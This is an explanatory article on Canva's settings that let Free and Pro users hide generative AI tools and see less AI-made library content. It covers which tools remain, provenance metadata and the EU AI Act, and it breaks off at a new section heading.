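# Canva's switch for turning off generative AI

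## What is Canva, and how did AI become part of it?

Canva is an online design platform where people, most of them without design training, make presentations, posters, social media graphics, videos and similar material. The Australian company that makes it is also called Canva. *Canva will let users switch off most generative AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that the company was adding settings to remove most generative AI from the app. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, video, code or designs, usually from a written request. The generative AI switch hides most of the tools that do this, and the AI content setting reduces the amount of AI-made material in Canva's library searches and recommendations. Both settings are for people on the Free and Pro plans. How much they change depends on how much AI Canva had added by then, over about four years.

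### How people make a design

Canva's founders started the company in 2012 and launched the product in 2013, for people who found professional design software expensive and hard to learn. A user picks a format, such as a slide deck or an A4 poster, and then a template, a complete layout with stand-in text and pictures. The user then types over the text, drags in photos and icons from Canva's content library (its stock of templates, photos, graphics and other elements), changes the fonts and colours, and downloads or shares the result, none of which requires generative AI. According to the company, templates replaced the blank page and drag-and-drop replaced pixel-by-pixel editing (Agile Brand Guide, *Canva Unveils Canva AI 2.0, Reimagining How The World Designs and Works*).

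Each photo, headline or shape in a Canva design stays a separate object, so a user can move the headline without disturbing the photo behind it, and a colleague can open the same file later and correct a date. An ordinary AI image generator produces one flat picture, so a misspelt word in it can't be edited as text. Much of Canva's later work on AI went into generating designs whose parts can be edited separately.

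Canva had more than 265 million monthly users in April 2026, of whom just over 31 million paid, according to BusinessWorld's *Canva AI 2.0 brings agentic, automation features* (2026). Its annualised revenue was $4 billion, including $500 million from business customers. The company became known for social media graphics, but it now also competes with Microsoft Office and Google Workspace. Gordon (2026) reported in *Canva’s productivity push is starting to gain traction* that users had made 4.5 billion presentations and 1.4 billion documents by September. In Southeast Asia, more than half of the presentations start on a phone.

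### Free, Pro and organisation plans

Individuals can use the Free plan or pay for Pro, which opens more of the content library and allows more use of AI. Organisations have their own plans, including Teams, Business, Education and Nonprofit. Gordon (2026), in *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools*, described price tiers rising to $100 a month. Cliff Obrecht, Canva's cofounder and chief operating officer, called AI use at the top tier "almost all-you-can-eat", though limits remain on the most powerful models.

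Every Canva plan, including the free one, has a monthly AI allowance that all the AI tools share. Canva sorts the tools into Standard, Premium and Ultra classes, and access to each class depends on the plan. Free users get at most 200 uses of the Standard tools a month, and fewer if their requests are complicated.

Unlike a personal account, an organisation's Canva account has a manager who controls which features members can use. The University of Cape Town places people who qualify for its subscription in a shared workspace when they sign in with a university email address, and it manages the brand kits and shared templates there centrally. At the University of California, San Francisco, which opened its accounts in December 2025, people who join the university's team keep their earlier designs in their own accounts, according to UCSF's *Canva Frequently Asked Questions*. The same person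 can therefore use Canva under an employer's rules in one account and under only Canva's own rules in another.

### The first generative tools

Dream Lab is the simplest example of generative AI in Canva. A user types a description, such as a lighthouse in the style of a watercolour, and gets new pictures. According to TechRadar's *Canva unveils new image generator* (2024), the tool launched that year with up to 15 styles, including 3D renders and illustrations, and could use a reference image as a guide. Background Remover also uses AI, but it cuts the backdrop out of a photo the user already has. Canva calls it an editing tool, and later used this distinction to decide what the switch would hide.

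Canva introduced generative AI about two years before Dream Lab. *Canva's shift to prompt-driven design*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, dates Text to Image and Magic Write to 2022. Gordon says Canva added generative AI in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The dates probably differ because one refers to first trials and the other to general release. Text to Image, in the editor's side panel, made a picture from a description. Magic Write drafted text, at first in Canva's document editor. Magic Design came later and produced a whole draft layout from a short request.

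In October 2023 Canva collected its AI tools under the name Magic Studio. Magic Media made images and video clips from text, and Magic Switch converted finished designs into other formats, such as a presentation into a document. The rest of the editor worked as before, and someone laying out a poster by hand could ignore these tools. Gordon recalls that Canva was wary of advertising its services as "AI" in 2023 and preferred "magic". Several tools still have "magic" in their names, so a user who wants to avoid AI can't just look for buttons labelled "AI".

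Sacra credits the new AI tools with solving the blank-page problem, the trouble people without design experience have getting started. Canva's original solution, templates, already helped with this too, which helps explain why some users could see the AI tools as clutter while others took to them at once.

### From separate tools to an assistant

The first product named Canva AI appeared on 10 April 2025. It was a conversational assistant that users could speak or type to. According to *Canva Create 2025* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), it could generate text, design slides, create images, edit photos and resize layouts. Users had previously needed to know which tool did what, but they could now make any kind of request through one box on the homepage.

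On 30 October 2025, Canva added its own design model, the trained software that generates designs. Canva had previously relied heavily on other companies' models. It trained the new model on its own design elements, and the model produced layers and objects that users could edit, rather than the flat picture an image generator would have returned (Mehta, 2025, *Canva launches its own design model*). If a generated poster had the wrong date, the user could click on the date and retype it. The same launch included "Ask @Canva", an assistant that users could ask for design advice while they worked (The Letter Two, 2025, *Canva’s New Design Model and AI Assistant*).

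### Canva AI 2.0

Canva AI 2.0, launched in Los Angeles on 16 April 2026, was a much larger change. Obrecht described it as the move from a design platform with AI tools to an AI platform with design tools. The way people now start a design partly justifies this marketing line.

The user selects Canva AI in the homepage's side navigation, types or dictates a request, and chooses whether to create a design, an image, a document, code or a video clip. The user can also attach files, refer to earlier Canva designs or have the software search the web. Depending on the type of design, the result opens in the editor immediately or after another click. The assistant is also in the editor's side navigation, so the conversation can continue there. Canva says in its help pages that version 2.0 keeps revising the design in response to further messages, whereas version 1.0 was built around a single request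 and a single result.

Two mechanisms make this possible. The first, which Canva calls orchestration, is a layer of software that works out which of Canva's tools a request needs and runs them in combination. A user who asks for a campaign to launch a summer product range should get the whole set of materials, each in the right format, rather than a single picture. The industry calls AI that carries out several steps towards a goal in this way "agentic". The second builds on the design model of 2025. Because the output consists of separate objects, the assistant can replace a photo or shorten a headline without changing anything else on the page. The user can also stop the conversation at any point and finish the design by hand.

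Other parts of the release take the assistant well beyond the page that the user has open:

- Memory. The assistant writes an "About Me" page from the user's design history, updates it over time and draws on it for later designs.
- Connectors. It can take in material from Slack, Notion, Zoom, Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, for example to turn the transcript of a meeting into a summary.
- Scheduling. A user can set up to ten tasks to run daily, weekly or monthly, such as a batch of social media posts every Friday. Canva runs them in the background and sends a notice when each is done.
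- Brand settings. The assistant applies an organisation's fonts, colours and style to new designs, and can restyle old ones when the brand changes.

There were also spreadsheets that fill in researched data automatically, a coding tool that accepts web pages made elsewhere, and Template Remix, which uses AI to rework a template the user picks. Template Remix brought generative AI into Canva's templates, which had been the alternative to generating a design.

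For someone who would rather design without AI, where the assistant appears probably matters more than the list of features. Forrester's *Canva Recasts Itself As An AI Platform For Enterprise Work* (2026), a research firm's advice to corporate buyers, says that templates helped millions of people begin quickly, but users still had to know which format they needed and how to shape it. Now they begin by describing a goal. Forrester counts this as a gain for employees short of time or confidence, and it may well be. A practised user who already knows which template to open gains less from the change and has one more thing on the screen.

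Canva first released version 2.0 as a research preview, an early version for a limited group, and then widened access. In September 2026 it was available on Pro, Teams, Business and Nonprofit plans, while Free and Education users still had version 1.0 and limited monthly use of tools such as Magic Write. Since nearly nine in ten users do not pay, most people who opened Canva that autumn had version 1.0 of the AI assistant. The cost of running AI held back a wider release of version 2.0.

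Even so, use was growing. Obrecht said in April that use of Canva AI had tripled in a year, and the venture capital firm a16z ranked Canva third in the world among generative AI products on the web by monthly users. But Canva had a huge audience before it had any generative AI, so its monthly user count doesn't measure how many people came for the AI.

### Canva Craft and the position before the switch

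Mirchandani (2026), in *Canva enters the AI image generation race with Craft*, reported the last big addition, an image model called Canva Craft, on 22 October 2026, four weeks before the news of the switch. Craft first plans the composition, including where the objects and lettering go, and then renders the picture. This is meant to produce legible text and accurately placed objects, which posters and menus need and which image generators have often botched. Canva trained the model on millions of templates that people had made for the library, not on photographs, according to EconoTimes' *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering* (2026). Another tool, Magic Layers, can break the finished image into editable parts.

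Canva presented Craft as its first image generation model, and Europa Press' *Canva introduce su propio modelo de generación de imágenes* (2026) reports the company's statement that its research team built and trained it from scratch. Canva had already listed another image generator, Lucid Origin, among its proprietary models in April. "First" presumably means the first it built entirely in-house; it had bought the image-generation company Leonardo AI in 2024. The interface changed little, since Canva added Craft to Dream Lab, where users were already generating images. Unlike Canva AI 2.0, Craft was available to everyone from the start, including Free users.

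By then AI could start a design, fill it, revise it and produce new ones on a schedule. In a copy of its help centre page *Canva AI Frequently Asked Questions* from 9 September 2026, Canva says that Canva AI "is a core feature and can't be fully turned off". "Canva AI" is the name of the assistant, not of every AI tool in the product, and "fully" leaves open the possibility of turning it off in part. Canva offered a way to control access to AI features only to administrators of teams and schools, and listed none for people with individual Free or Pro accounts.

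## What do the two new settings do, and how are they used?

On 19 November 2026, ten weeks after the date of that help page, Canva announced AI Controls, which gave individual users a control that only administrators had held until then. Canva calls the generative AI switch the Generative AI Control and the AI content setting the AI-Generated Content Control, according to *Canva משיקה את AI Controls* (לנגרמן, 2026), a report on the Israeli technology site Gadgety that draws on Canva's own post.

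Canva presented the choice as a matter of taste. Jornal 24 Horas' *Canva agora deixa você desligar recursos de IA generativa em criações* (2026) includes a Portuguese version of the company's statement, in which Canva says that some people find AI the most exciting creative tool of a generation, others prefer to work without it, and everyone should be free to choose.

Free and Pro users get both settings at no extra cost. On the day of the announcement, Washenko wrote that Canva "is rolling out" the settings, which usually means a release in stages. The same day, Jornal 24 Horas, a Brazilian site carrying a report by TecMundo, said they already worked in the Brazilian Portuguese version, including for Free accounts, and showed a screenshot of one of the menus. Six days later, the Gadgety report listed them as available to everyone on both plans. Some accounts may have received them a few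 days after others.

### Hiding the generative tools

The menu path for the generative AI switch comes from TecStudio's *Canva libera controles para ocultar recursos de IA generativa* (2026):

1. Open the profile menu and select Settings.
2. Select Permissions.
3. Turn off "Enable generative AI features".

The switch is on by default, and turning it off hides the generative AI tools throughout Canva. Jornal 24 Horas names three of them: the Canva AI assistant, Magic Write, and Magic Edit, which changes part of a picture according to a written request.

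Both Brazilian reports say that the switch hides "compatible" generative features. This means Canva has chosen which tools the switch covers, and some tools that use AI stay in place. These include Background Remover and Magic Grab, which selects an object in a photo so that the user can move it.

To get the tools back, the user returns to the same page and turns the switch on again. Canva allows this at any time and as often as the user likes.

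### Seeing less AI-made material in the library

The AI content setting is on a different page:

1. Open the profile menu and select Settings.
2. Select "Your account".
3. Find the part on AI personalisation.
4. Turn on "showing less AI-generated content".

This setting is off by default, and turning it off again restores the ordinary search results. Someone who wants as little AI as possible has to turn the generative AI switch off but this setting on, which is easy to get wrong.

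With the setting on, search results and recommendations show fewer AI-made templates and elements and more work by human designers and illustrators. Canva pays these people when users include their work in designs, as לנגרמן notes, so the setting could also shift a little money towards them. As the word "less" in the label indicates, Canva doesn't promise to remove all AI-made material, and Collins (2026) warns in *You can now turn off AI content and features on Canva* that the filtering is not fully accurate.

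### Does turning off the tools also change the library?

Some coverage gives the impression that one switch both disables the AI tools and makes AI-made material in the library less visible. gen-ai.news' *Canva Adds Toggle to Disable Generative AI Features* (2026), a short news summary, describes a single toggle that does both. The headline of Collins's article refers to "one simple switch", although the article's description mentions "toggles". In China, the headline of IT之家's *在线设计与出版工具Canva推出“AI开关”，可关闭绝大部分AI工具* (2026) also refers to an "AI switch", but the article describes a separate "reduce AI" option for library searches.

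The more detailed reports strongly indicate that the two settings are separate. TecStudio says that one controls the generative tools and the other controls what appears in searches and recommendations, and Jornal 24 Horas gives a different menu path for each. A user who turns off only "Enable generative AI features" will therefore still see AI-made backgrounds and graphics in the library. Anyone who relied on the shorter summaries could easily miss this.

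### Phones, desktop apps and the browser

Neither of the Brazilian reports gives separate steps for the phone or desktop apps. The closest guidance is a Canva help page for administrators, *Setting up permissions for your team*, which says they can manage permissions in a web browser on a computer or phone but doesn't mention the apps. The generative AI switch is on a page with the same name, so users may have to change it in a browser too.

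Canva describes the tools as hidden across the platform, which suggests but doesn't confirm that the setting applies to the account on every device. An older version of the mobile app might still show the tools until the user updates it. Someone who designs mostly on a phone may want to open the app after changing the switch to check that Canva AI has gone.

### What happens to existing designs

The AI content setting affects only what Canva offers after a user turns it on. It doesn't remove AI-made content from existing designs. If a user placed an AI-made background in a flyer in October and turned the setting on in November, the background would stay in the flyer until the user replaced it by hand.

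Turning off generative AI should not affect pictures and text that a user has already generated, since the switch hides tools and a generated picture is an object on the page like any uploaded photo. Whether the tools also disappear from old designs is less clear. Canva's *Change access to Magic and AI features* explains that a change to the older administrator controls applies to new designs, while Magic features remain available in existing designs where someone has already used them. If the personal switch follows the same rule, a person who used Magic Write in a brochure would still find it on reopening the brochure. The phrase "across the platform" suggests instead that the tools would disappear from old designs too. A user can check by opening an old design with the switch off.

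### How administrators control AI for other people

TecStudio describes the new settings as extending to Free and Pro users the controls that administrators of Business, Enterprise, Teams and Education accounts already had. That is a fair description of their purpose, but the two sets of controls differ a good deal in who makes the choices and how specific those choices can be.

| Account | Who decides | How finely | AI tools by default |
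|---|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro | Each user, for that user alone | One switch for all the tools it covers | On |
| Teams, Business | The team's owner and administrators, for all members | Tool by tool | On for all members |
| Enterprise | Administrators of the organisation and, if allowed, of each team | Tool by tool and group by group | Set by the organisation |
| Education | School or organisation administrators | Tool by tool; by group or class on some plans | On for teachers and administrators, mostly off for students |

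An administrator opens Settings and then Permissions from the profile menu, as a Free or Pro user does, but sees a much longer page. Its Magic and AI tab has a menu for each tool, where the administrator chooses "Everyone", "No one" or "Select roles and groups", and then saves. Canva's *Setting up group or class permissions* lists 16 entries under Magic and AI, including Magic Write, Magic Design, Dream Lab, Canva Code and Canva AI. A company can therefore let its staff draft text with Magic Write but forbid them to generate pictures. A Pro user can't do this with the new switch, which hides the covered tools together.

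Administrators can control access by group on the Enterprise plan and on two of the education plans, District and Campus. Canva gives the example of a company that restricts AI tools to its leadership. When administrators choose selected groups, Canva automatically includes all administrators, so they can't shut themselves out. Once a group has a permission, Canva also stops people from joining it through a shared link, so that nobody gets AI tools by accident.

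On Canva Enterprise and Education, an organisation's administrator can set defaults for every team and decide whether team administrators can override them. A team administrator who finds a menu locked has to ask the organisation's administrator to change the setting.

Canva's default settings are more cautious for schools than for companies. Students have only Magic Media, Dream Lab and Magic Insights unless an administrator allows more. Generative AI apps, the add-ons that run inside the editor, are also off for students by default. The selection is odd because it lets students generate pictures from a description with Magic Media and Dream Lab, but doesn't let them use Magic Write to draft a caption.

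Some related tools remain available even when an administrator chooses "No one" for an AI feature. If an administrator disables AI advice, Canva's Help Assistant still answers questions about how to use Canva but stops commenting on the design. If an administrator turns off Magic Design or Canva AI, members can still build designs by hand from their organisation's brand kit and templates, although they may no longer be able to generate new designs in the brand's style.

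The administrator controls have no close equivalent of the AI content setting, which even Free users have. Administrators can block the template library, photos, audio, video, graphics, stickers and other elements, each separately. But none of the permissions on Canva's list separates AI-made material from human-made material, so an administrator who wanted to keep AI-made graphics away from staff would have to block human-made graphics too.

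Members of an organisation's account who dislike the tools still have to contact their administrator, though they can hide the tools in a personal Free account if they have one. Nonprofit accounts do not appear among the plans that got the new settings or among those with the older controls.

### One poster under four combinations

Suppose a Pro subscriber is making an A4 poster for a choir's winter concert. She needs a layout, a line of text to draw people in, a snowy background and a photo of the choir, which she has on her computer.

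If she has never changed either setting, she can describe the concert to Canva AI and get a whole poster to revise, or she can choose a template and do the work herself. Magic Write will suggest the line of text. When she searches the library for a background, the results may include images Canva made with AI as well as work by human illustrators. She then uploads the photo, cuts out the choir with Background Remover and puts the singers in front of the snow.

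Now she turns off the generative tools and leaves the library as it is. Canva AI disappears from the homepage and the editor, so she starts from a template and writes the line of text herself. Background Remover still works on the photo. Her search for a snowy background returns the same results as before. These can include AI-generated images, so her poster may contain AI-made material even though she generated nothing and may believe she turned AI off.

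The reverse combination, with the tools visible and the AI content setting on, would suit a fair number of people. A user who finds writing text tedious can let Magic Write draft it and still have a better chance of finding a background that an illustrator drew and earns money from. The setting doesn't restrict what she makes herself, so if she doesn't like any background in the library, she can generate one in Dream Lab.

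With the tools hidden and the AI content setting on, a user works much as she would have before 2022. She picks a template, types her text, searches for images and uploads her own. The search results can still include AI-made backgrounds, but less often. If she starts from a copy of last year's poster instead of a template, the copy keeps any AI-made pictures that were in the original.

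## Which AI tools keep working, and is Canva's dividing line sound?

Background Remover still works when generative AI is off because Canva hides AI tools only if they create new content. TecStudio reports that Magic Grab stays available for the same reason. Most of Canva's tools are easy to classify by this test. Magic Grab is harder because moving an object uncovers part of the scene that the camera never recorded, which Canva must fill in.

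### What disappears and what stays

The press reports name only some of the tools. "Not reported" in the table means that they don't place the tool on either side.

| Tool | What it does | With generative AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Canva AI | Makes designs, pictures and text in a conversation | Hidden |
| Magic Write | Drafts text | Hidden |
| Magic Edit | Adds or replaces something in part of a photo | Hidden |
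| Magic Expand | Extends a photo beyond its edges | Hidden |
| Background Remover | Cuts the subject out of a photo | Stays |
| Magic Grab | Lifts an object so that the user can move or resize it | Stays |
| Magic Eraser | Deletes an object from a photo | Not reported |
| Image Upscaler | Enlarges and sharpens a photo | Not reported |
| Magic Layers | Splits a flat picture into editable parts | Not reported |

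The evidence for the two remaining tools is good. Cristiano Ghidotti tried the switch for Punto Informatico's *Canva fa un passo indietro sull'AI* and found that the buttons for removing a background and moving an object were still there. Qué!'s *Canva estrena interruptor para apagar su IA* (2026) names the same two. The evidence for Magic Expand is thinner because it comes from gen-ai.news, the short summary that merged the two settings into one. But Magic Expand creates new picture area, so Canva's own rule would hide it. The rule should also hide Dream Lab and Background Generator, which makes a backdrop from a written description.

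Canva's marketing does not draw this line. Its product page *Make complex edits simple with our AI photo editor* presents Magic Edit, Background Generator, Magic Eraser, Magic Grab, Background Remover and Image Upscaler together as AI photo editing. PetaPixel's *Canva Is Quickly Amassing a Collection of AI-Based Photo Editing Tools* (July 2025) likewise grouped grabbing and moving subjects with relighting a scene and expanding the frame. Canva's *AI Product Terms* (2024) applied the same rules to Magic Grab, Magic Eraser and Background Remover as to Magic Expand. This doesn't contradict the new setting, whose label refers only to generative AI, but a user who turned the setting off could still open the photo editor and find tools that Canva had advertised as AI.

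The press has also given two versions of Canva's reason. TecStudio and לנגרמן report that the remaining tools don't create new content, which is a claim about the result. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026), relaying the technology site Engadget, goes further and reports that these tools don't use generative AI, which is a claim about the method. Both claims are easy to accept for Background Remover.

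### Selecting pixels and inventing them

Cutting a subject out of a photo requires deciding which pixels belong to which object, a task engineers call segmentation. They train a neural network on many photos in which someone has already traced the outlines. The network then calculates how likely each pixel in a new photo is to belong to the subject. The result is a mask, a sort of stencil with the same dimensions as the photo. Background Remover keeps what is inside the mask and makes the rest transparent.

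At the edges the stencil has to allow for partial cover, because a single pixel can hold some hair and some of the wall behind it. Image editors describe this with a number α between 0 and 1, the share of the pixel that belongs to the subject. When the user puts the subject in front of a new background, the colour of each pixel is

C = αF + (1 − α)B

where F is the colour of the subject and B is the colour of the new background. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a singer's hair has a brightness of 40, the wall of the rehearsal room has 100, and hair covers 60% of one pixel. The camera recorded 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 64. Against snow with a brightness of 240, the pixel should become 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 240 = 120. To get there the software has to work back from the recorded 64 to the hair's own 40, or a faint rim of wall will remain around the singer's head. So even a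 clean cut-out involves some estimating. But the estimate concerns something the camera did photograph, and nobody looking at the poster would say that the software had added anything to the choir.

Generative fill creates content that the photo doesn't contain. Canva's *Use Magic Edit to add, replace, and modify photos* explains that the user brushes over part of a photo and describes what should appear there. Canva calls this generative fill and runs the tool on Google's Nano Banana model. Many image generators work by diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to millions of pictures and train a network to predict the noise so that software can subtract it. To fill a gap, such a generator puts pure noise in the brushed area and removes it in steps. At each step, the network uses the written request and the surrounding pixels so that light and texture match at the border. Running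 the same request again can produce a different result.

Image expansion is the same operation, except that the gap is outside the original frame. In *Go wherever your imagination takes you*, Adobe describes its version as filling the expanded canvas with new content. If a user widens a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel photo to 1,500 by 1,000, the software has to supply 500,000 pixels, a third of the finished picture.

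The two kinds of tool also fail differently. When segmentation goes wrong, an ear is missing or a bit of chair remains, and the user can compare the result with the original photo. When software fills in an area, it may put a plausible window on a wall that has none, and nothing in the file would show the mistake because the filled area has no original. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, and it supports Canva's rule as it applies to Background Remover.

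### What does Magic Grab put behind a moved object?

Magic Grab begins with segmentation. The user clicks on an object or brushes over it, selects "Grab", waits while Canva processes the photo, and can then drag the object elsewhere. But a photo has only one layer, so if a singer stood in front of a curtain, the file has no pixels for the part of the curtain behind her.

The amount of missing background depends on the edit. If a singer occupies an area 200 pixels wide and 600 high, moving her 50 pixels to the right uncovers a strip of 50 by 600, or 30,000 pixels. Enlarging her in place uncovers nothing. If the user lifts her out and deletes the rest of the photo, Magic Grab does the same job as Background Remover, and the missing background doesn't matter.

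Canva's documentation doesn't explain how Magic Grab fills that strip. According to an unofficial copy of the help page *Make your photo selectable and customizable with Magic Grab*, the user can move the object "while keeping its background", whereas Background Remover leaves only the subject. The page also says that a user who has deleted the grabbed object can click on Magic Grab again to restore the original background image, which suggests that the tool changes the background.

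Users describe the change more directly. The how-to site All Things How says AI automatically fills the space where the subject used to be so that it blends with its surroundings. The newsletter Koalabites says Magic Grab lifts the selected area off the image and replaces the background underneath, with decent but imperfect results. Neither account comes from the tool's engineers, but they agree with each other and with the clue in the help page, so Magic Grab almost certainly adds pixels that were not in the photo.

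Canva has published nothing that settles whether Magic Grab uses generative AI to fill gaps. Photo editors could fill them well before the current generation of AI. Adobe added Content-Aware Fill to Photoshop in 2010, and it worked by copying small patches from elsewhere in the same photo and fitting them together. If Magic Grab works like that, Canva can fairly describe it as editing existing material. If it uses a diffusion model or something similar, it is doing on a small scale what Magic Edit does, and the report that the remaining tools don't use generative AI would be wrong.

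Other companies classify the same step as generative. Microsoft calls the object remover in its Designer app Generative Erase because it generates new pixels to fill the space. Microsoft contrasts this with ordinary erasing, which leaves a hole.

The difficulty is clear if the user wants to remove a litter bin standing next to the choir in the photo. The switch hides Magic Edit, which could remove the bin, but she can still select it with Magic Grab and press delete. Koalabites describes using Magic Grab this way to clear buttons and other items from screenshots. With either tool, software paints over the place where the bin stood.

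Canva's phrase "new content" therefore has to mean something narrower than new pixels, and the most sensible reading is new subject matter. Magic Edit can put a reindeer next to the choir, while Magic Grab can only extend the curtain that is already there. On that reading the dividing line is sound, and it probably matches what most people would call making something with AI. However, it depends on what the user asks for rather than what the software does.

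### Erasing, upscaling and splitting into layers

Like Magic Grab, Magic Eraser has to fill the space left behind in a photo, but filling that space is its whole job. In *Remove clutter on pictures with Magic Eraser*, Canva tells users to brush over a distraction and watch it disappear, but doesn't explain how the space is filled or call the tool generative. If Magic Grab counts as editing, Magic Eraser should stay available too, for consistency. The press reports don't mention Magic Eraser, so users who rely on it can check whether it is still in the photo editor after they turn generative AI off.

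Image Upscaler raises a different problem because it adds pixels throughout a picture but no new objects. Doubling the width and height of a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel photo turns one million pixels into four million. The simplest method averages neighbouring pixels, which makes the picture larger but softer. AI upscalers usually add detail typical of the images they were trained on, such as separate eyelashes where the small photo had a dark smudge. The eyelashes look realistic but may not match the person's own. Canva describes the tool as enhancing image quality and doesn't say which method it uses. The tool would stay on if the switch covered only tools that add new subject matter, but it would be among the first turned off if the switch covered tools that add new pixels.

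Magic Layers resembles Magic Grab applied to the whole picture. If a headline covers part of an illustration, separating the two leaves a hole in the illustration where the headline was. Canva says that Magic Layers works best with graphic designs and illustrations and that each use draws on the monthly AI credits. Its use of credits doesn't show whether the switch turns it off, because the AI allowance also covers tools that aren't generative.

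### How a file records the use of AI

Canva's second reason for its line concerns what happens after a user downloads a design. TecStudio reports that Background Remover and Magic Grab add no AI label to the design's metadata, because Canva reserves that label for AI-generated content. According to לנגרמן, this keeps social networks from wrongly labelling the work as AI-made.

Provenance metadata is information stored in a file about how the file was made. It isn't visible in the picture. The most widely adopted standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which brought together an Adobe-led initiative and a project Microsoft had set up with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times. The resulting records are publicly called Content Credentials.

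When someone uses a qualifying generative tool in an Adobe app, the app attaches a C2PA record to the file. The record can include the application, the AI model, the date and time, and whether AI generated the whole work or only modified it. The company that issues the record signs it digitally. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in Marketo Engage* describes the result as tamper-evident because the signature no longer matches if someone alters the picture or the record.

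A C2PA record can contain a code from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. Software can also write the code into a picture's ordinary metadata without a signature. The code "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a generative model made the picture, and "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that the picture mixes generated and other material, such as a photo with a generated object in it. A third code, "algorithmicallyEnhanced", covers minor corrections by an algorithm. Software could use that code for background removal without labeling the picture AI-generated.

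TikTok and Meta read this metadata when a user uploads a picture and apply a label without asking the user, according to the marketing firm Make Influence. Most platforms then strip the metadata from the file, so someone who downloads the picture usually can't read the record that led to the label.

The metadata can also disappear earlier. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant* warns that extracting an image from a PDF may remove it, and taking a screenshot has the same effect. So a marker is fairly strong evidence that someone used generative AI, but a missing marker is only weak evidence that no one did. The same caution applies to Canva's statement, in which Canva promises that the remaining tools add no marker of their own. An AI-made picture already in the design may still contain one.

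Adobe faces the same classification problem. It attaches C2PA metadata for generative tools but not for what it calls traditional AI-powered features, and users can't turn the marking off. According to Adobe's *Content Credentials in Fresco*, artists using the drawing app can add the statement "Created without generative AI" to their work. In both cases Adobe, like Canva, separates generative AI from other AI. Unlike Canva, Adobe can record that generative AI has only modified a photo. If Magic Grab does fill its gaps with a generative model, a Canva user could publish a photo with a generated patch and no record of it.

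Anyone can test Canva's statement about the marker by turning generative AI off, uploading an ordinary photo and moving an object in it with Magic Grab. They can then download the result and open it in Adobe's Inspect tool, which displays any C2PA metadata. The test wouldn't show how Canva filled the gap left by the object.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Canva's concern about mistaken labels has a precedent. In May 2024, Meta began labeling pictures on Facebook and Instagram "Made with AI", based partly on C2PA and IPTC metadata. Photographers soon found the label on real photos. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a picture he had taken of a basketball game. In other cases, a photographer had used a generative tool in Photoshop to remove a speck or a small object. Photoshop had correctly recorded the tool's use in the metadata, but Meta's label implied that AI had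 made the photo.

Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" in July 2024. In September, it kept the label visible on pictures that AI had generated but moved it into the post's menu for pictures only edited with AI. Meta still reads a file's metadata on upload, so what an editing program writes there affects how the post appears.

This makes Canva's policy valuable to photographers and small businesses. If Background Remover wrote an AI marker into every file, a shop that cut its own shoes out of photos might have to explain to customers that the shoes were real. Canva is right to leave the marker out of plain cut-outs. But photographers' complaints in 2024 were about removals and retouching, the kind of edit that Magic Grab also makes possible. Meta responded by keeping the information and displaying it less prominently, whereas Canva doesn't record it, which spares users more trouble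 but leaves viewers less informed.

### The EU's exemption for standard editing

Since 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has also required providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty does not apply where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The Act doesn't prescribe the C2PA standard, but Adobe chose it to meet the EU's requirements and those of the California AI Transparency Act.

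Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but a compromise that the European Parliament and the member states reached in May gave providers whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Most of Canva's generative tools had this extra time, which ended about two weeks after Canva announced the switch. Canva Craft came out in October, so it probably had no extra time.

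The exemption resembles Canva's line, and Background Remover fits comfortably within it. People have cut subjects out of photos for as long as there has been photo editing, first with scissors, and the subject stays as the camera recorded it. The resemblance is only partial, however. Canva asks whether a tool creates new content, while the Act asks whether the editing is standard and how far it changes the material or its meaning. The two tests can give different answers for the same tool:

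- A user removes a speck of dust from the sky with Magic Edit. A generative model has supplied the new patch, so Canva counts the tool as generative. The photo means exactly what it meant before, and the Act might well exempt the edit.
- A user takes a photo of a crowded reception and moves a politician across the room with Magic Grab, so that she appears to be talking to a man she never met. Canva counts this as editing. Few of the pixels are new, but the meaning of the photo has changed completely, and the second exemption would be hard to claim.

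Canva could still argue that moving an object is standard editing whatever the user does with it, because designers have long done this by hand. The Act joins its two exemptions with "or", so a tool needs to meet only one. Regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as "standard editing". For now, the Act broadly supports distinguishing generating from editing, but it doesn't show that Canva has classified every tool correctly.

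Canva, as the provider, has the marking duty. The person who publishes the picture has a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but false depictions of people, places or events. The asset management company Canto explains in *EU AI Act* that the obligation to add a visible label belongs to whoever actively uses an AI system to create or manipulate the content. Turning off generative AI in Canva doesn't remove that obligation.

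### Users who want no AI at all

The best argument for Canva's line is that it suits the most likely reason for using the switch, which is that people want to do the creative part themselves, such as writing the text and choosing the pictures. Tracing the outline of 30 singers with a mouse is not the creative part, and few people would want to go back to doing it. If the switch also removed Background Remover, users would have to give up a tool they like to get rid of tools they don't, and many would leave generative AI on. Ghidotti called the arrangement a fair compromise after finding both editing tools still on the screen.

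Other people object to AI for reasons unrelated to who does the creative work, such as how companies collect training pictures or how much electricity data centres use. Segmentation networks also learn from large collections of photos and run on servers, so the difference between selecting pixels and inventing them doesn't matter to these users. They can avoid using Background Remover and Magic Grab, but Canva has no setting that hides them.

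Outside rules can create the same need. If a poster competition bans generative AI, a cut-out made with Background Remover should be acceptable, but a photo rearranged with Magic Grab could be challenged because nobody outside Canva knows how the tool fills the gap. If the rules ban all AI, neither tool is allowed, yet the switch leaves both on the screen and neither adds a marker to warn the entrant or the judges. Canva could help both groups by publishing a full list of the tools the switch hides and explaining how Magic Grab and Magic Eraser fill the space behind an object. An additional option to hide every AI tool would serve people who want no AI, while leaving Background Remover available to everyone else.

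## How well can Canva filter AI-made material from its library?

The AI content setting is harder to implement than the generative AI switch. Canva can hide Magic Write just by removing its button, but to show fewer AI-made backgrounds, it has to identify which ones AI made. How easily it can do that depends on where each item came from.

### Where library items come from

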